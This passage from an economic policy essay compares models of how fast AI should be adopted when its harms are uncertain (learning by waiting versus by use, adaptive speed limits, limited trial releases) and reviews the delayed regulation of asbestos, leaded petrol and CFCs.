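People who want to defer deployment can use this argument, but so can people who want to defer rules, because the cost of a precaution may also be irreversible. Suppose a factory emits a substance that has a 30 per cent chance of being harmful, in which case it does 30 million of damage in each of two periods. A filter costs 15 million and has no resale value. Installing it at once is better than doing nothing, which costs 18 million on average. But if the owner will learn after the first period whether the substance is harmful, waiting to decide costs less still. The average is then 13.5 million, made up of 9 million in early damage and 4.5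 million for a filter that is bought only if needed. The option value here comes from not having bought the filter yet.

The answer changes again if the substance stays in the soil, because a late filter would then be useless. Waiting would cost 18 million on average, so the owner should install the filter now. Option value favours whichever course is easier to reverse, so a fair comparison has to count both irreversible harm and unrecoverable spending. Publishing a model's weights resembles draining the marsh because nobody can undo it, while acquiring staff and equipment to comply with a rule resembles installing the filter because the company cannot get the money back.

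Both examples also assume that the truth comes out after one period, whatever anyone does. If it doesn't, the government that spares the marsh gives up 10 million and then faces the same choice, knowing no more than before.

### Acemoglu and Lensman: time brings the answer

The best-known argument for adopting AI slowly relies on what can be learned by waiting. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. In a disaster, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's power, and some of those sectors cannot switch back.

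Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. Let *μ* be the probability that people give to it, and let *λ* be the rate at which it would arrive if it were coming. As long as nothing happens, *μ* changes each year by

*μ̇* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*)

A quiet year is reassuring because it is more likely if no disaster is coming. It reassures people most when they are unsure, and less as *μ* approaches 0 or 1. Acemoglu and Lensman give a numerical example in which *μ* starts at 20 per cent and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average, so *λ* is 0.05. At first, *μ* falls by 0.8 percentage points a year. It reaches about 8 per cent after 20 quiet years and 3 per cent after 40.

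A sector should switch once the extra output outweighs the expected loss. If the two technologies suit every sector equally well, the condition is

*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O* ÷ (*ρ* − *h*) + (*D* − 1)*N* ÷ (*ρ* − *g*)]

The left side is the gain from switching today, the new technology's output *N* minus the old technology's output *O*. On the right side, *μλ* is the yearly chance that the disaster strikes, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket is the present value, at discount rate *ρ*, of what a trapped sector loses. It gives up the old output, which would have grown at rate *h*, and suffers damage of *D* times the new output, which grows at rate *g*. As *μ* falls, more sectors pass the test, beginning with those where the damage would be smallest. Adoption therefore starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure the technology is safe.

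The formula implies that if the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. To find today's value of a lasting loss, the first year's loss is divided by *ρ* − *g*, the discount rate minus the growth rate. With a discount rate of 4 per cent, a loss that begins at 1 a year and grows by 2.6 per cent a year is worth 1 ÷ 0.014, or about 71, today. If it grows by 3.8 per cent, it is worth 1 ÷ 0.002, or 500. Faster growth also makes the benefits larger, but a short delay hardly reduces them because most of them lie far in the future.

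Acemoglu and Lensman calculate that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 per cent. Working through their formula year by year shows that the faster-growing technology should enter its first sector after about 9 years, compared with 18 for the slower one, because it pulls ahead of the old technology sooner. But after 40 years the slower-growing technology should be in nearly four-fifths of sectors and the faster one in only about three-tenths. The longer wait for full adoption also depends on the damage being large, because faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the new technology's output.

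These dates are illustrations. Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that damage would be one to five times a sector's output and that half the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back. They got the 20 per cent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser misuses. They also had to assume that growth stays below the discount rate, because otherwise the benefits would be infinite. The model therefore cannot represent an intelligence explosion.

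The treatment of learning is a bigger weakness. In the slower-growing case, no sector uses the technology for the first 18 years, yet the probability people assign to a disaster falls from 20 to about 9 per cent over that time, without any experience of the technology in use. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption for simplicity and argued that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They acknowledged that people might learn more from early adoption and left the matter to later work. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, raised the same point in reply to an earlier version of the paper, and added that rival nations strengthen the case for moving fast.

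Even if society should wait, companies might not. A firm that bears only part of the damage will adopt AI too early, and firms may adopt it in the wrong order, because the most harmful uses can be among the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A single tax on all uses of AI would slow adoption but leave the order unchanged. A temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors could change the order, but only if the government knows which sectors those are.

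### Gans: only use brings the answer

Some developers deny that waiting teaches much. In a 2025 interview quoted in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said he expected serious problems with cybersecurity and biology, but that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn".

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans models a planner who decides in each of two periods what share of the possible uses of AI to allow. In his model, if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of uses allowed. A planner who allows no uses therefore learns nothing, while one who allows them all learns for certain whether AI is harmful.

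The following figures show how much depends on this assumption. Let full use bring a benefit *b* of 1 in each period, and let it also do damage *d* of 4 if AI is harmful. The chance of harm, *μ*, is 0.3. The discount factor, *δ*, is 0.9, which means that a gain in the second period counts for nine-tenths of the same gain now. On average, one period of full use is worth

*b* − *μd* = 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2

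A planner who could learn nothing would therefore leave AI alone. Suppose first that people learn only by use.

- *Waiting* is worth 0. The planner reaches the second period knowing no more than before, and again declines.
- *Adopting now, if people can reverse it,* costs 0.2 on average in the first period and reveals the truth. There is a 70 per cent chance that AI is safe, in which case the planner continues and gains 1. Otherwise the planner stops. The total is −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = +0.43.
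- *Adopting now, if nobody can reverse it,* also reveals the truth, but the planner cannot act on it. The total is −0.2 + 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.38.

Now suppose that people learn by waiting. Laboratory studies have a 50 per cent chance of discovering a real harm during the first period, and using the technology provides no further information.

- *Waiting* has a 15 per cent chance (0.3 × 0.5) of turning up a harm, in which case the planner never adopts AI. In the other 85 per cent of cases, the chance of harm falls to 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 17.6 per cent, and adopting AI is worth 1 − 0.176 × 4, or about 0.294. The total is 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.294 = +0.225.
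- *Adopting now, if people can reverse it,* brings the same knowledge but costs 0.2 in the first period. The total is −0.2 + 0.225 = +0.025.
- *Adopting now, if nobody can reverse it,* is again worth −0.38.

| How people learn | Wait | Adopt now, reversible | Adopt now, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| By use | 0 | +0.43 | −0.38 |
| By waiting | +0.225 | +0.025 | −0.38 |

If adoption is reversible, the planner should go ahead at once when people learn by use and hold back when they learn by waiting, even though the benefits, the damage and the chance of harm are the same in both cases. If adoption is irreversible, holding back is better than full adoption however people learn, but waiting has value only if they can learn in the laboratory.

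The value of waiting also depends on how well the laboratory's studies detect harm. In this example, a clean result justifies adoption only if the studies would catch at least 22 per cent of real harms. If they would catch fewer, the planner should ignore the result, and waiting is worth nothing. For waiting to be better than a reversible launch that reveals everything, the studies would have to catch about 75 per cent.

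Gans's published conclusions fit the table, but one of his formulas needs correcting. Full reversible adoption is worthwhile as long as *b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b* is positive, which means that *μ* is below

(1 + *δ*)*b* ÷ (*d* + *δb*) = 1.9 ÷ 4.9 ≈ 39 per cent

The January 2024 manuscript has *d* − *δb* in the denominator, which would raise the limit to 61 per cent. That limit is inconsistent with the manuscript's own payoffs, under which adoption would lose 0.55 at a 50 per cent chance of harm. The error makes early adoption look safer than the model implies, but it doesn't undermine the main argument. In the abstract of the version published in *Economic Policy* in 2025, Gans still argued that learning by use generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it.

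If they cannot, the planner can limit the damage by allowing only some uses at first, so that society is stuck only with those if the news is bad. At a 20 per cent chance of harm, starting with about two-thirds of uses is worth 0.43, compared with 0.38 for allowing all of them at once. At 26 per cent, where full adoption loses on average, starting with just under half is worth about 0.12. Gans concludes that even a pessimist may have reason to adopt a little of an irreversible technology to learn about it. But this holds only in a narrow range. At the worked example's 30 per cent, the best partial start is worth about −0.07 and the planner should wait, although the manuscript's formula implies a partial start there too.

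In the newspaper commentary *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans concluded that people should run more small experiments with AI while they can still limit the damage, and should find ways to make adoption easier to reverse. In the worked example, if people learn only by use, making an irreversible technology reversible raises the value of the best choice from 0 to 0.43.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

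In practice people learn in both ways at once, from scaling up a technology and from the passage of time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both in one model, where a developer decides at each date how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The two may also depend on each other. A side effect might appear only after many people have used a product for several years, so neither a short mass launch nor a long study of a few users would reveal it.

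The developer in this model may know more than the regulator. It is also too willing to take risks, because it bears too little of the harm or keeps too much of the gain. Koh and Sanguanmoo conclude that an *adaptive speed limit* would protect society best if the regulator didn't know what the developer knew or exactly what it wanted.

1. The regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology at each date if it were in control and had only its own information.
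2. That level becomes the developer's limit for the time being. Below the limit the developer decides freely and pays no tax, and it may not go above it.
3. As evidence arrives from use or from study, the regulator recalculates the limit. Good news raises it. Bad news keeps it where it is, because nobody can undo what the developer has already done.

For example, a regulator might let a company offer a new system to 100,000 people in the first year. If that year and the accompanying studies went well, the regulator might raise the limit to a million. If they went badly, the company could keep its existing users but add no more.

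Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no rule in their model guarantees society a better result in the worst case than the speed limit. If a developer that is keener to expand than society stays below the limit, it has probably learned something discouraging or expects to, and society does at least as well as it would have done at the limit. The regulator therefore only has to prevent excessive speed and doesn't need to find out what the developer knows. They also prove that the speed limit is the only rule with this worst-case guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later for one that was at least as good in every case and better in some. Companies' conditional commitments have lacked this property.

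The proof doesn't determine what the limit should be. To calculate it, the regulator has to estimate how likely the technology is to be harmful and how much harm it would do at each scale, which are the facts in dispute. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They were also wary of applying the idea too early. Writing in June 2026, they thought the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from continued scaling.

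### A trial before the final decision

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles recommend a simpler, two-step arrangement in a May 2026 preprint. When the possible harm to others is large and uncertain, the regulator first permits a release to a limited number of users. It then reviews the results and either approves a general release or orders the developer to withdraw the product.

A larger trial is more likely to be informative but also exposes more people. In the model, the chance that a trial with *m* users produces useful information is (*m* ÷ *κ*)^*α*, where *κ* is the number of users that would make it certain and *α* is less than 1. If *κ* is a million and *α* is 0.5, a trial with 10,000 users has a 10 per cent chance of being informative and one with 250,000 users has a 50 per cent chance. The first users raise this chance the most, so some trial is always worthwhile in this model as long as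 people can reverse the release.

Developers would run trials voluntarily, but Guerreiro and colleagues argue that they would enrol too many people and release too many harmful products afterwards. Developers ignore most of the harm to others and tend to be more optimistic than the public. Economists' usual remedy is a tax equal to the harm. A tax on actual damage doesn't restrain a developer that sincerely believes its product is safe, because it expects to pay almost nothing. A tax on expected damage would have to be adjusted for each developer's private beliefs, and to pay less, developers would pretend to be more worried than they were. A direct limit on the number of users avoids both problems.

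Limited releases have precedents. In 2015, Britain's financial regulator began letting firms test products on limited numbers of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the idea. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, which they describe as an attempt to learn about the risks before a wider release. They report that when they first presented their work, many people found it implausible that a company would do this.

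A trial helps only if somebody collects the right information. Thousands of American patients took thalidomide while its application was pending, yet the discovery that it caused birth defects came from Germany.

Guerreiro and colleagues handle irreversibility less convincingly. They represent it by giving the second period no weight, so trials have no purpose and the regulator allows or forbids each product according to its expected effects. But a release can be irreversible for the people in the trial while the decision about everyone else remains open. Gans's calculation at a 26 per cent chance of harm shows that a small irreversible start can be worth making for that reason.

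### What the models leave out

All four models deal with uncertainty about a known kind of harm. The planner knows that AI may do damage, assigns a probability to it, and recognises it when it occurs. A planner in a state of ignorance, who doesn't know what to look for, can do none of this. They cannot say what share of real harms a laboratory would catch, and so cannot tell how reassuring it is when the laboratory finds none. In the Acemoglu and Lensman model, *μ* falls every year in which nothing happens. But a year without observed harm is reassuring only if somebody is looking for the harm, and hardly anyone was in the early years of BSE.

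Harms that stay hidden for a long time cause a similar problem, as with the diseases caused by asbestos, which take decades to appear. Gans assumes that full use reveals a harm within one period. Suppose instead that it does so with probability *s*. Reversible adoption in the worked example is then worth

−0.2 + 0.9 × (0.9*s* − 0.2)

This is positive only if *s* is above about 47 per cent. If the harm takes several periods to appear, early adoption brings a loss without providing any information. A planner who mistook the absence of visible harm for proof of safety would continue and expect to lose 0.38, the same as if adoption had been irreversible from the start.

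The models also leave out rivalry between developers or countries. Koh and Sanguanmoo model a single developer, and Guerreiro and colleagues model a single developer in a single country. Rivalry could make waiting more attractive or less. Suppose that two countries face Gans's choice, that people learn only by use, and that any harm stays within the country that adopts AI. If one country goes first, the other can learn the truth by watching. The country that waits loses nothing in the first period and expects 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.63, compared with 0.43 for the country that went first. Each would therefore like the other to go first, but if both wait, both get nothing.

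Governments and companies in AI more often worry about the opposite, that whoever goes first will gain a lasting advantage. Such an advantage would raise the value of adopting now in every row of the table without making the technology any safer. Waiting while others adopt also stops being safe if the harm crosses borders, as a computer worm or an epidemic would, because the country that waits then bears some of the damage without having had the benefits.

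Finally, each model covers a single technology that is either harmful or not, and evidence about it stays valid. With AI, both kinds of learning must partly start again with each new system, because years of safe experience with a chatbot that only answers questions are weak evidence about a successor that can act on its own.

### Which kind of learning suits which harm

Gans suggests that laboratory studies are reliable when the process under study behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as is usually true of medicines, building materials and physical products. They are less reliable when the effects depend on how people respond, particularly if people adjust slowly and influence one another.

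Developers can largely study the risk of attacks on computer systems in the laboratory. OpenAI's tests revealed Astra's hacking ability before release, which counts against Altman's claim that shipping products is the only way to deal with these risks. The tests could not show how many criminals would use such a model or how quickly defenders would repair the flaws, but a developer doesn't need to know either to see that the ability requires safeguards. For this risk, delaying release for testing provides useful knowledge within weeks or months.

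Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's article, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without a real market. An experiment can measure how much faster a clerk works with a chatbot, but not whether employers will respond by dismissing clerks or giving them more to do, since that depends on wages, competitors and customers. A government that postponed AI in offices for five years to study this would probably learn little.

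Even if people can learn about AI's harms only by using it, governments can limit the damage done in the meantime. Gans recommends spending in advance on social security, retraining, cybersecurity and trustworthy archives. He suggests, for example, a library of historical records with time stamps that nobody can alter, so that people could recognise later forgeries. Such measures reduce *d* in the model. They also reduce the need to learn, because it matters less whether a harm is real if people can cope with it.

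Gans gives education as an example of a field where people learn about AI mainly by using it. Chatbots may discourage pupils by making homework easy to fake, but over a longer period they may provide personal tuition that schools could never afford. Acemoglu and Lensman give education as an example of irreversibility, because a school system that relies on chatbots may be unable to remove them even once they clearly harm learning. If both are right, a full launch is the choice worth −0.38 in the table, and people learn nothing by waiting without a trial. The best option is to introduce chatbots in some schools and compare them with others over several years. This trial would still miss effects that arise only when every pupil has a chatbot, such as a change in how much employers value a school certificate.

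People may not be able to learn from use when the harm is loss of control over a very capable system. In Gans's model, early adoption is valuable only because the planner can stop in a second period, and after a catastrophe there might be no second period. Knowledge of this harm therefore has to come from tests, theory and experience with weaker systems. Delay gives researchers time for this work, but the more damage is possible, the better their tests have to be. In the worked example, tests that found no harm justified adoption if they would have caught at least 22 per cent of real harms. If the damage were 100 instead of 4, they would have to catch about 98 per cent.

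## What happened when early warnings were set aside: asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs

Calculations about waiting assume that somebody studies the danger during the delay and that somebody then acts on the findings. The histories of asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs are long enough to check both assumptions. In each case, a competent person warned of the danger early, the people in charge had reasons for not acting at once, and researchers have since learned enough to estimate the harm caused by the delay. The fullest accounts of asbestos and leaded petrol come from the European Environment Agency. It chose cases in which the warning had proved right, so they show the harm done by ignoring a true warning, but not how often warnings are true.

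### Asbestos: a century from warning to ban

Companies began mining asbestos at Thetford in Canada in 1879. The fibres resist fire, and within twenty years manufacturers had developed more than 100 products from them. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, listed asbestos work among four dusty trades that were demonstrably injuring workers. A government medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, jagged, glass-like particles. Other women inspectors made similar reports in 1909 and 1910. Policymakers and politicians received these reports and ignored them, although nobody refuted them, according to Gee and Greenberg in *Asbestos*.

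Doctors also had early evidence that asbestos was harmful. In 1899 Montague Murray of Charing Cross Hospital in London saw a 33-year-old man with diseased lungs who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The man said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his first workroom. Murray described the case to a government inquiry into industrial diseases in 1906, but added that factories now took considerable trouble to keep the dust down, making the disease less likely. The committee left asbestos off its list, and nobody checked whether the other nine workers had died. Also in 1906, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work and included designs for equipment to capture the dust, but his report had no more effect than Murray's evidence.

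The British government's Factory Department looked into asbestos again in the 1910s and twice found too little evidence to justify further action. By 1918, American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. Insurers may have accepted weaker evidence than the government did because they would have had to pay claims if they had waited for proof.

The British government finally commissioned a proper study after several deaths and medical reports in the 1920s. In 1930 its inspectors, Merewether and Price, reported on 363 asbestos workers. About a quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. The rate was 66 per cent among those with at least twenty years in the job and zero among those with less than four. These figures were probably too low, because the inspectors examined only current employees and missed anyone who had left because of illness. In 1931 Britain introduced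 the world's first rules on asbestos dust, with medical checks and compensation.

The rules had little effect. The authorities brought only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. The rules also covered only parts of the manufacturing process, even though insulation workers and others who used the finished material faced greater risks.

By then researchers had found worse diseases. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers at the Turner Brothers factory in Rochdale had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The company had asked him to do the study, and its directors tried to suppress the result. In 1960 doctors in South Africa published the histories of 47 people with mesothelioma, a very rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. All but two had been in contact with asbestos, some of them only as children playing on mine dumps. A few months of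 exposure seemed to be enough to cause the disease. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused it.

In its next regulations, in 1969, Britain set a limit on factory dust without considering cancer. Tighter controls, including licences for contractors who removed asbestos, came in 1984, after a television documentary about Alice Jefferson, who had worked in an asbestos factory for a few months and later developed mesothelioma. France banned all asbestos in 1997, and Britain adopted a ban in 1998 that took effect in 1999. Canada challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization and lost. The judges held that a country may rely on a respected minority of scientists and does not need to quantify the risk.

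### Why "no evidence of harm" meant so little

Lung cancer usually appeared 20 to 25 years after a worker's first exposure to asbestos, and mesothelioma after about 40. For most of that time, a healthy workforce was little evidence that asbestos was safe.

Suppose that the dust in a factory with 200 workers will eventually give one in ten of them mesothelioma, but that only 2 per cent of those 20 cases appear within ten years. The factory can then expect 0.4 cases in the first decade, and the chance of seeing none is about 67 per cent. An inspector who began by thinking the dust equally likely to be deadly or safe should, after ten years without a case, still put the chance that it is deadly at 40 per cent. If half the cases appear within 40 years, the chance of seeing none by then falls to about 1 in 20,000, so the absence of cases would be strong evidence that the dust is safe. But if the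 dust is deadly, by then it is too late to save most of the workers it will kill.

Growth in the use of asbestos made the danger look smaller still. If use grows by 5 per cent a year and deaths follow 40 years later, this year's deaths result from use at about one-seventh of today's level.

Manufacturers could also answer evidence of harm by pointing to improvements. By the time deaths revealed the danger of old conditions, the factories had usually become less dusty, and nobody could know the risk of the new conditions for another few decades. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna". Murray had reasoned this way in 1906. At a conference in 1964, a new study of the Rochdale workers still suggested that the hazards to life might have disappeared completely.

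Healthy survivors also made asbestos work look safer than it was. When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a trade union adviser, workers told him about retired colleagues who had spent decades in the factory and still came to the annual pensioners' party. The colleagues whose health would have shown the danger were too ill to attend or had died. Deane had described the same mistake in 1898. She wrote that every unhealthy trade has old workers who seem to thrive on it, and that only statistics comparing deaths would settle the matter. She didn't have the time or opportunity to collect them, and nobody asked her successors to do so for thirty years.

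### What the asbestos interval cost

In 1999 the epidemiologist Julian Peto estimated that the European Union would have about 250,000 cases of mesothelioma over the following 35 years. Including lung cancer and asbestosis, asbestos could cause a total of 400,000 deaths. Earlier government action would not have saved all of these people, and asbestos also saved lives by preventing fires. In 1967 the *Lancet*, a British medical journal, claimed that asbestos could save more lives than it endangered. But substitutes existed for most uses by the 1970s, and many American oil refineries had insulated their pipes with mineral wool in the 1940s and 1950s.

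A Dutch study for Greenpeace tried to isolate the harm caused by delaying a ban on asbestos. The Netherlands banned it in 1993, with 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030, along with 67 billion guilders in building and compensation costs. The study estimated that a ban in 1965, soon after most experts had accepted the link with mesothelioma, would have prevented about 34,000 of these cases and saved 41 billion guilders.

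These figures allow a rough check on the earlier arithmetic about delay. Waiting 28 years raised the cost from 26 billion guilders to 67 billion, or about 3.4 per cent a year. That is only slightly above a discount rate of 3 per cent, so after discounting, the early ban was not much cheaper. The comparison is crude because the Dutch would have paid either amount over several decades. Even so, nearly all of the case for the earlier date rests on the 34,000 people.

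### Leaded petrol: a question left for later

Officials neglected a question about asbestos that they could have asked. An official committee did ask the right question about leaded petrol, in writing, but the government then left it to the industry.

In 1921 chemists at General Motors (GM) found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol prevented knock, in which the fuel ignites too early in the engine. Lead was a well-known poison. In 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that the additive would be a "serious menace to the public health", because lead dust would probably linger near the ground in busy streets. The service's head, Surgeon General Hugh Cumming, asked GM's chairman whether anyone had considered this. In a reply quoted by Needleman and Gee in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Thomas Midgley, the chemist in charge, said that GM had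 given the question serious thought, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", and expected the streets to contain too little lead to detect.

GM then paid a federal agency, the Bureau of Mines, to test the additive on animals. In 1924, GM, Standard Oil and the chemical company DuPont created the Ethyl Corporation to make the additive, and the new company had the right to approve the bureau's drafts. The bureau's staff had to write "ethyl" instead of "lead" even in internal letters.

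In late October 1924, workers at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate. Five died within about a week, and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. At least six more had died at DuPont and GM plants. The day after the fifth death at Bayway, the Bureau of Mines published a report that found no danger to the public. Specialists including David Edsall, the dean of Harvard Medical School, objected that the bureau had tested too few animals for too short a time.

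Cumming called a conference in Washington in May 1925. The industry's speakers argued that leaded petrol was essential to American progress, that every innovation involves risk, that the dead workers had been careless, and that nobody had shown any danger to the public. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God". Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, thought that 27 months of public use should have revealed any poisonings. He was a paid consultant to Ethyl. A week earlier he had written privately that he shared some of the critics' concerns but feared that restrictions would hold back human progress.

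The critics thought the industry should have to prove the additive safe. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on lead, pointed out that a company can control conditions in a factory but nobody can control a whole country. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a speech from that April in which the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson had predicted that poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the government noticed.

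The conference lasted less than seven hours. Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. The committee had seven months to study 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers, and concluded in 1926 that there were "at present" no good grounds for a ban, provided that the government regulated the sale and use of leaded petrol. It added that longer exposure might lead to chronic disease and that conditions might change once leaded petrol became common. It wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the Public Health Service to ask Congress for money to continue it.

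The committee's decision was defensible on the evidence it had. It was a provisional decision of the kind Collingridge later recommended, except that nobody was required to do the follow-up research, and the Public Health Service never did it. The Service recommended a maximum amount of the additive per gallon, which Ethyl accepted voluntarily, and the government issued no regulations. Sales resumed with no deadline for new findings and no agreement on what evidence would stop them again.

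### Robert Kehoe's standard of proof

The research went to Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist at the University of Cincinnati who had been the industry's first speaker at the 1925 conference. GM, DuPont and Ethyl gave an initial $130,000 for a laboratory there, which he directed. According to Needleman and Gee, the companies conducted and paid for all studies of the additive over the next forty years. In *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, Needleman (1998) calls Kehoe the lead industry's designated spokesman.

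Kehoe put the burden of proof on the people who suspected harm, and he counted only obvious illness as harm. By this standard, leaded petrol was safe until somebody could show that it had visibly poisoned members of the public. His method made such a finding unlikely. He first compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant. When the second group also had lead in their excreta, he concluded that lead was naturally present in people and so could not do much harm. Critics objected that everyone in the plant had breathed the fumes. Kehoe then tested farmers in a remote village outside Mexico City, found lead in them as well, and took this as confirmation.

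To illustrate Kehoe's mistake, suppose that exposed workers carry 30 units of lead, the comparison group carries 20, and people in an unpolluted world would carry almost none. If every unit does equal damage, comparing the two groups reveals only a third of the damage to the workers. Kehoe needed to compare them with people who had no modern lead in their bodies, and there may have been none alive by the time he looked.

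Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had worked out the age of the Earth, got around this by measuring lead in old Greenland ice, deep Pacific fish and ancient mummies. He had learned to keep stray lead out of his samples. In 1965 he argued that people carried hundreds of times as much lead as their ancestors had before industry. Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. After Patterson turned down research money from Ethyl, the Public Health Service did not renew its contract with him, and the American Petroleum Institute ended another.

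At a Senate hearing in 1966, Kehoe testified that there was still no evidence of danger to the public. He also said that he had been more responsible than anyone else in the country for developing information on the subject. Because this was nearly true, his statement that there was no evidence carried little weight.

### How the lead came out

The phase-out of leaded petrol began because lead ruins the platinum in catalytic converters. In 1970 GM, which had sold Ethyl eight years earlier, announced that it would fit new cars with converters to meet the new Clean Air Act, so these cars needed unleaded petrol.

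Because older cars would have gone on burning leaded petrol for years, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted a second rule to protect health. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009), Bridbord and Hanson, the two officials who drafted the rule, recall that they were new to the agency and got the job mainly because nobody else was available. Nearly all published studies of lead in petrol favoured the industry, which had paid for most of them. The EPA's first proposal, in February 1972, tied the limit to the amount of lead in city air, but the evidence linking lead in air to lead in blood was weak. The agency rewrote the proposal to focus on children, who swallowed lead in dirt and dust near busy roads. A court then ordered the agency to decide within 30 days, and the final rule of December 1973 aimed to cut lead emissions from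 cars by 60 to 65 per cent by 1980.

Ethyl and DuPont sued the EPA and at first won. In 1976 an appeals court upheld the rule, holding that under a precautionary law "regulatory action … should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm". The EPA had acted on reasonable suspicion, the standard Henderson and Hamilton had asked for in 1925.

The best evidence of how much lead people absorbed from petrol came only when refiners removed it. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead in American petrol fell by half, and the average blood lead level of Americans fell by 37 per cent. Longer study or use of leaded petrol could not have provided such a clear test. The average level in children fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000, though manufacturers also removed lead from food cans and new house paint during those years.

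*Ethyl lead gas history* dates the end of general American sales to 1986, while Needleman and Gee date the final phase-out to 1995. By 2013 nearly every country had followed. Needleman and Gee cite a calculation that the fall in children's blood lead is worth between $100 billion and $300 billion for each year's births in the United States, mainly through higher intelligence. The calculation covers lead from every source, but even a small part of that sum, repeated for each year of the half-century between the conference and the EPA's rule, would be very large. Needleman did some of the key research on lead and intelligence, so he is not a neutral historian of the subject. An international analysis of pooled data from seven groups of children, which he co-wrote, also found lower intelligence at higher blood lead levels.

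Europe's move to unleaded petrol also depended partly on chance. British campaigners wanted lead removed to protect children's health, while West Germany wanted catalytic converters, which lead damages, because air pollution was killing its forests. The two demands coincided, and in 1985 the European Community required its members to make unleaded petrol available. If somebody had invented a converter that tolerated lead, the campaigners might have had to win on the health argument alone.

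### CFCs: thirteen years from hypothesis to treaty

Manufacturers began using CFCs as refrigerants in the early 1930s because the gases were stable, had low toxicity and did not burn easily. They later put them into spray cans, foams and cleaning fluids. In 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock reported that almost all the gas ever made of the two main types was still in the air. He added that the gas presented "no conceivable hazard", as quoted in *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*. His measurement was right, and it raised the question of where the gases would eventually go.

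Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed an answer in 1974. High in the atmosphere, ultraviolet light would break the gases apart and release chlorine, which would then destroy ozone in a cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction frees the chlorine atom again, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs most of the Sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts.

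Governments and companies learned of the hypothesis at once because it appeared in a leading journal. Nineteen companies had already formed a panel to fund research on what happened to the gases, and it eventually spent at least $20 million on work at universities and government laboratories. The reason for waiting was that nobody had yet observed any ozone loss. But after further studies supported the hypothesis, the United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978. The European Community adopted a voluntary production limit the next year, according to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*.

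After that the effort weakened. Companies kept using the gases in refrigerators, foams and solvents. Public interest faded after the US National Academy of Sciences forecast in 1982 that continuing to produce the two main CFCs at the 1977 rate would eventually reduce the world's ozone by 5 to 7 per cent.

In 1985 Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a steep loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020) describes the loss as far worse than anyone had forecast. The forecasts had left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds, which Solomon and others proposed in 1986. Scientists had therefore missed the most important process despite eight years of well-funded research after the aerosol ban. RealClimate attributes the slow recognition of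 the ozone hole largely to poor communication between research groups.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Its preamble refers to "precautionary measures", an apt description because scientists were still flying over Antarctica that season to collect the measurements that confirmed chlorine as the cause of the ozone hole. In 1989 European ministers accepted a complete phase-out, and the parties eventually agreed on deadlines of 1996 for developed countries and 2010 for developing ones. *Grouping strategies for assessing and managing persistent and mobile substances* reports that by 2021 the world's use of ozone-depleting substances had fallen to 1.35 per cent of the 1986 level.

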